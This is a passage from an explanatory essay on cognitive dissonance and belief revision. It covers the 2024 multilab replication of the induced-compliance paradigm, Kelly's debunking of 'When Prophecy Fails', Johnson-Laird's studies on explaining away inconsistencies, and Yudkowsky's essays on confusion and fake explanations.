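Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. They started from a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had only ten people in each group. In nearly every laboratory, two groups argued for higher tuition fees, and a third group suggested other topics for the university to look into. The first two columns of figures use scales of 1 to 9, and the last two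 use scales of 1 to 5:

| Group | How free they felt to refuse | Change in favour of the policy | Felt uncomfortable | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| argued for it, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| argued for it, told to do so | 4.44 | 0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Being free to refuse had no detectable effect on how much people changed their minds. Arguing for the policy made a difference of about half a point, but even the students who argued for it remained strongly opposed.

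Critics objected that the students told to write the essay had still felt moderately free, so they too might have felt dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that the equivalent group had reported feeling even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers had counted as support for the theory. Other critics found that students who felt freer changed their minds more. But Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong opinions may both feel less free when they argue the other side and be harder to persuade.

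They also reviewed 104 earlier experiments of this kind, which averaged about 17 people per group. An experiment needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none of the earlier ones had that many.

The replication leaves open why arguing for a policy makes people like it more. Students who argued for the policy felt more discomfort and conflict, as Festinger would expect. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse were less favourable to the policy afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result, because people who have already changed their minds may feel better. The students may also have found some of their own arguments convincing.

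Festinger's other famous evidence came from a small group that believed in flying saucers. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers. When nothing happened, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that the most committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

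Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used the researchers' own notes to show that this account is badly misleading. The group had been recruiting for months. Riecken had joined under false pretences, and the members treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and declared that his doubts were gone. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically.

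Kelly's evidence about recruitment and interference is strong. His evidence that the members lost their faith is weaker, because it rests partly on their later silence, and he accepts that they defended the prophecy for a few days. Martin's remark in 1955 is also ambiguous, because Festinger could have argued that she was reducing dissonance by revising her memory of what she had expected. Sleegers and colleagues warn that a theory that allows so many ways to reduce dissonance may be impossible to refute.

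One commenter on LessWrong's page *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noticed that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team behaved much as their own theory predicts, since they spread the theory vigorously after their prediction had failed. But Kelly thinks they knew their account was false, in which case they were deceiving others rather than themselves.

There is still good evidence that arguing against one's own opinion is uncomfortable and shifts that opinion slightly. The claim that free choice is essential has lost most of its support, and the best-known case of belief growing stronger after a failed prediction no longer counts as evidence. The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test the 1959 result.

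### Explanations that hide a conflict

People do often respond to a conflict by explaining it. In research published in 2004, Philip Johnson-Laird, Vittorio Girotto and Paolo Legrenzi used examples like this one: if someone pulled the trigger, the gun fired; someone did pull the trigger; but the gun did not fire. Giving up one of these statements would restore consistency, but people tend to add something new, for instance that somebody had unloaded the gun. They do this even though, according to a long tradition that includes Gärdenfors, a reasonable person should change her beliefs as little as possible.

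Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *Cognitive changes from explanations*, argued that people find the explanation first and revise their beliefs because of it. If so, people who already have an explanation should correct the inconsistent statements faster, and in two experiments they did. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) suggests that people may do this because explanations guide future action better than a bare change of belief. Someone who thinks that the gun was unloaded, rather than just giving up the rule about the trigger, knows what to check next time.

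This supports the idea that conflict prompts explanation. But "to explain an inconsistency is often to explain it away," according to *Explanatory reasoning*, a page by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's research group. The five studies in their *Hidden conflicts* (2012) found that people had more trouble detecting an inconsistency once they had explained it.

The mistake may be less serious than it looks. A person who has decided that the gun was unloaded may now read the first statement as "if someone pulls the trigger, the gun normally fires", without noticing that she has changed the rule. All three statements can then be true. This is harmless if the gun really was unloaded, but if it was loaded, she no longer sees the conflict that might have led her to the real cause.

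People are also too confident in explanations of this kind. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that people rating explanations of inconsistencies considered a cause together with its effect more probable than the cause alone. In the example of the gun, that would mean rating "somebody unloaded it and there were no bullets in it" above "somebody unloaded it". But the longer explanation cannot be more probable, because whenever it is true, the shorter one is true too.

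A ready-made explanation may even make a surprising event as easy to forget as an ordinary one. Foster and Keane, in *The Role of Surprise in Learning*, gave 30 students stories like the one about Rebecca's swim and later tested their memory without warning. The students recalled 75% of the details of outcomes that were hard to explain, such as turquoise skin. They recalled 66% for surprising outcomes with a familiar explanation, such as red skin, and 65% for ordinary outcomes. The advantage for hard-to-explain outcomes is small, and turquoise skin may be memorable just because it is bizarre.

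### Relief without truth

An explanation can remove surprise without being true. Hempel and Oppenheim required explanations to be true, but Gärdenfors did not. In the lawn example, the sprinkler removes slightly more surprise than the rain does, so if rain was the real cause, an owner who wrongly blames the sprinkler is left less surprised than one who knows the truth.

This is a problem for anyone who uses surprise to decide both when to start looking for an explanation and when to stop. The owner who blames the sprinkler is no longer surprised, so by that rule she has no reason to check whether it ran. Peirce avoided the problem because he held that a hypothesis that removes surprise still has to be tested.

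Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, warned against such relief in his 2007 essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist*. Someone in an online chat had told him that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had said it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. This puzzled him, because he had read that ambulance crews took people to hospital even when they plainly weren't ill. He decided that the crew must have been very sure nothing was wrong, but in fact the friend had made the whole story up.

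Yudkowsky concluded that he should have taken seriously his sense that the explanation was a little forced. He advises treating confusion as a sign that either one's beliefs or the report is false. This is sensible for the same reason that people should doubt even a reliable witness who reports something very improbable.

In another essay from 2007, *Fake Explanations*, he describes an instructor who shows physics students a metal plate beside a radiator. The side next to the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Some students suggest this is "because of heat conduction", but the instructor had turned the plate round before they came in. They would have given the same answer if the near side had been the warm one. An explanation that fits both results equally well does not make either more probable, so it has an explanatory power of only 1 and fails Gärdenfors's test. The students' answer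 could relieve their confusion only because they did not ask what else it would explain. However, the test does not catch the false explanation about the sprinkler, because that explanation does make wet grass more probable.

Yudkowsky's advice cannot help people who feel no confusion, like the students who saw a black three of hearts as a three of spades. It also doesn't settle whether the belief or the report is wrong. The scholars who heard about stones falling from the sky noticed that these reports conflicted with their beliefs, and they blamed the reports. In 1803 the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to L'Aigle in Normandy, where people said that thousands of stones had just fallen. He questioned witnesses from village to village and found stones unlike the local rock. His report persuaded most of the remaining doubters.
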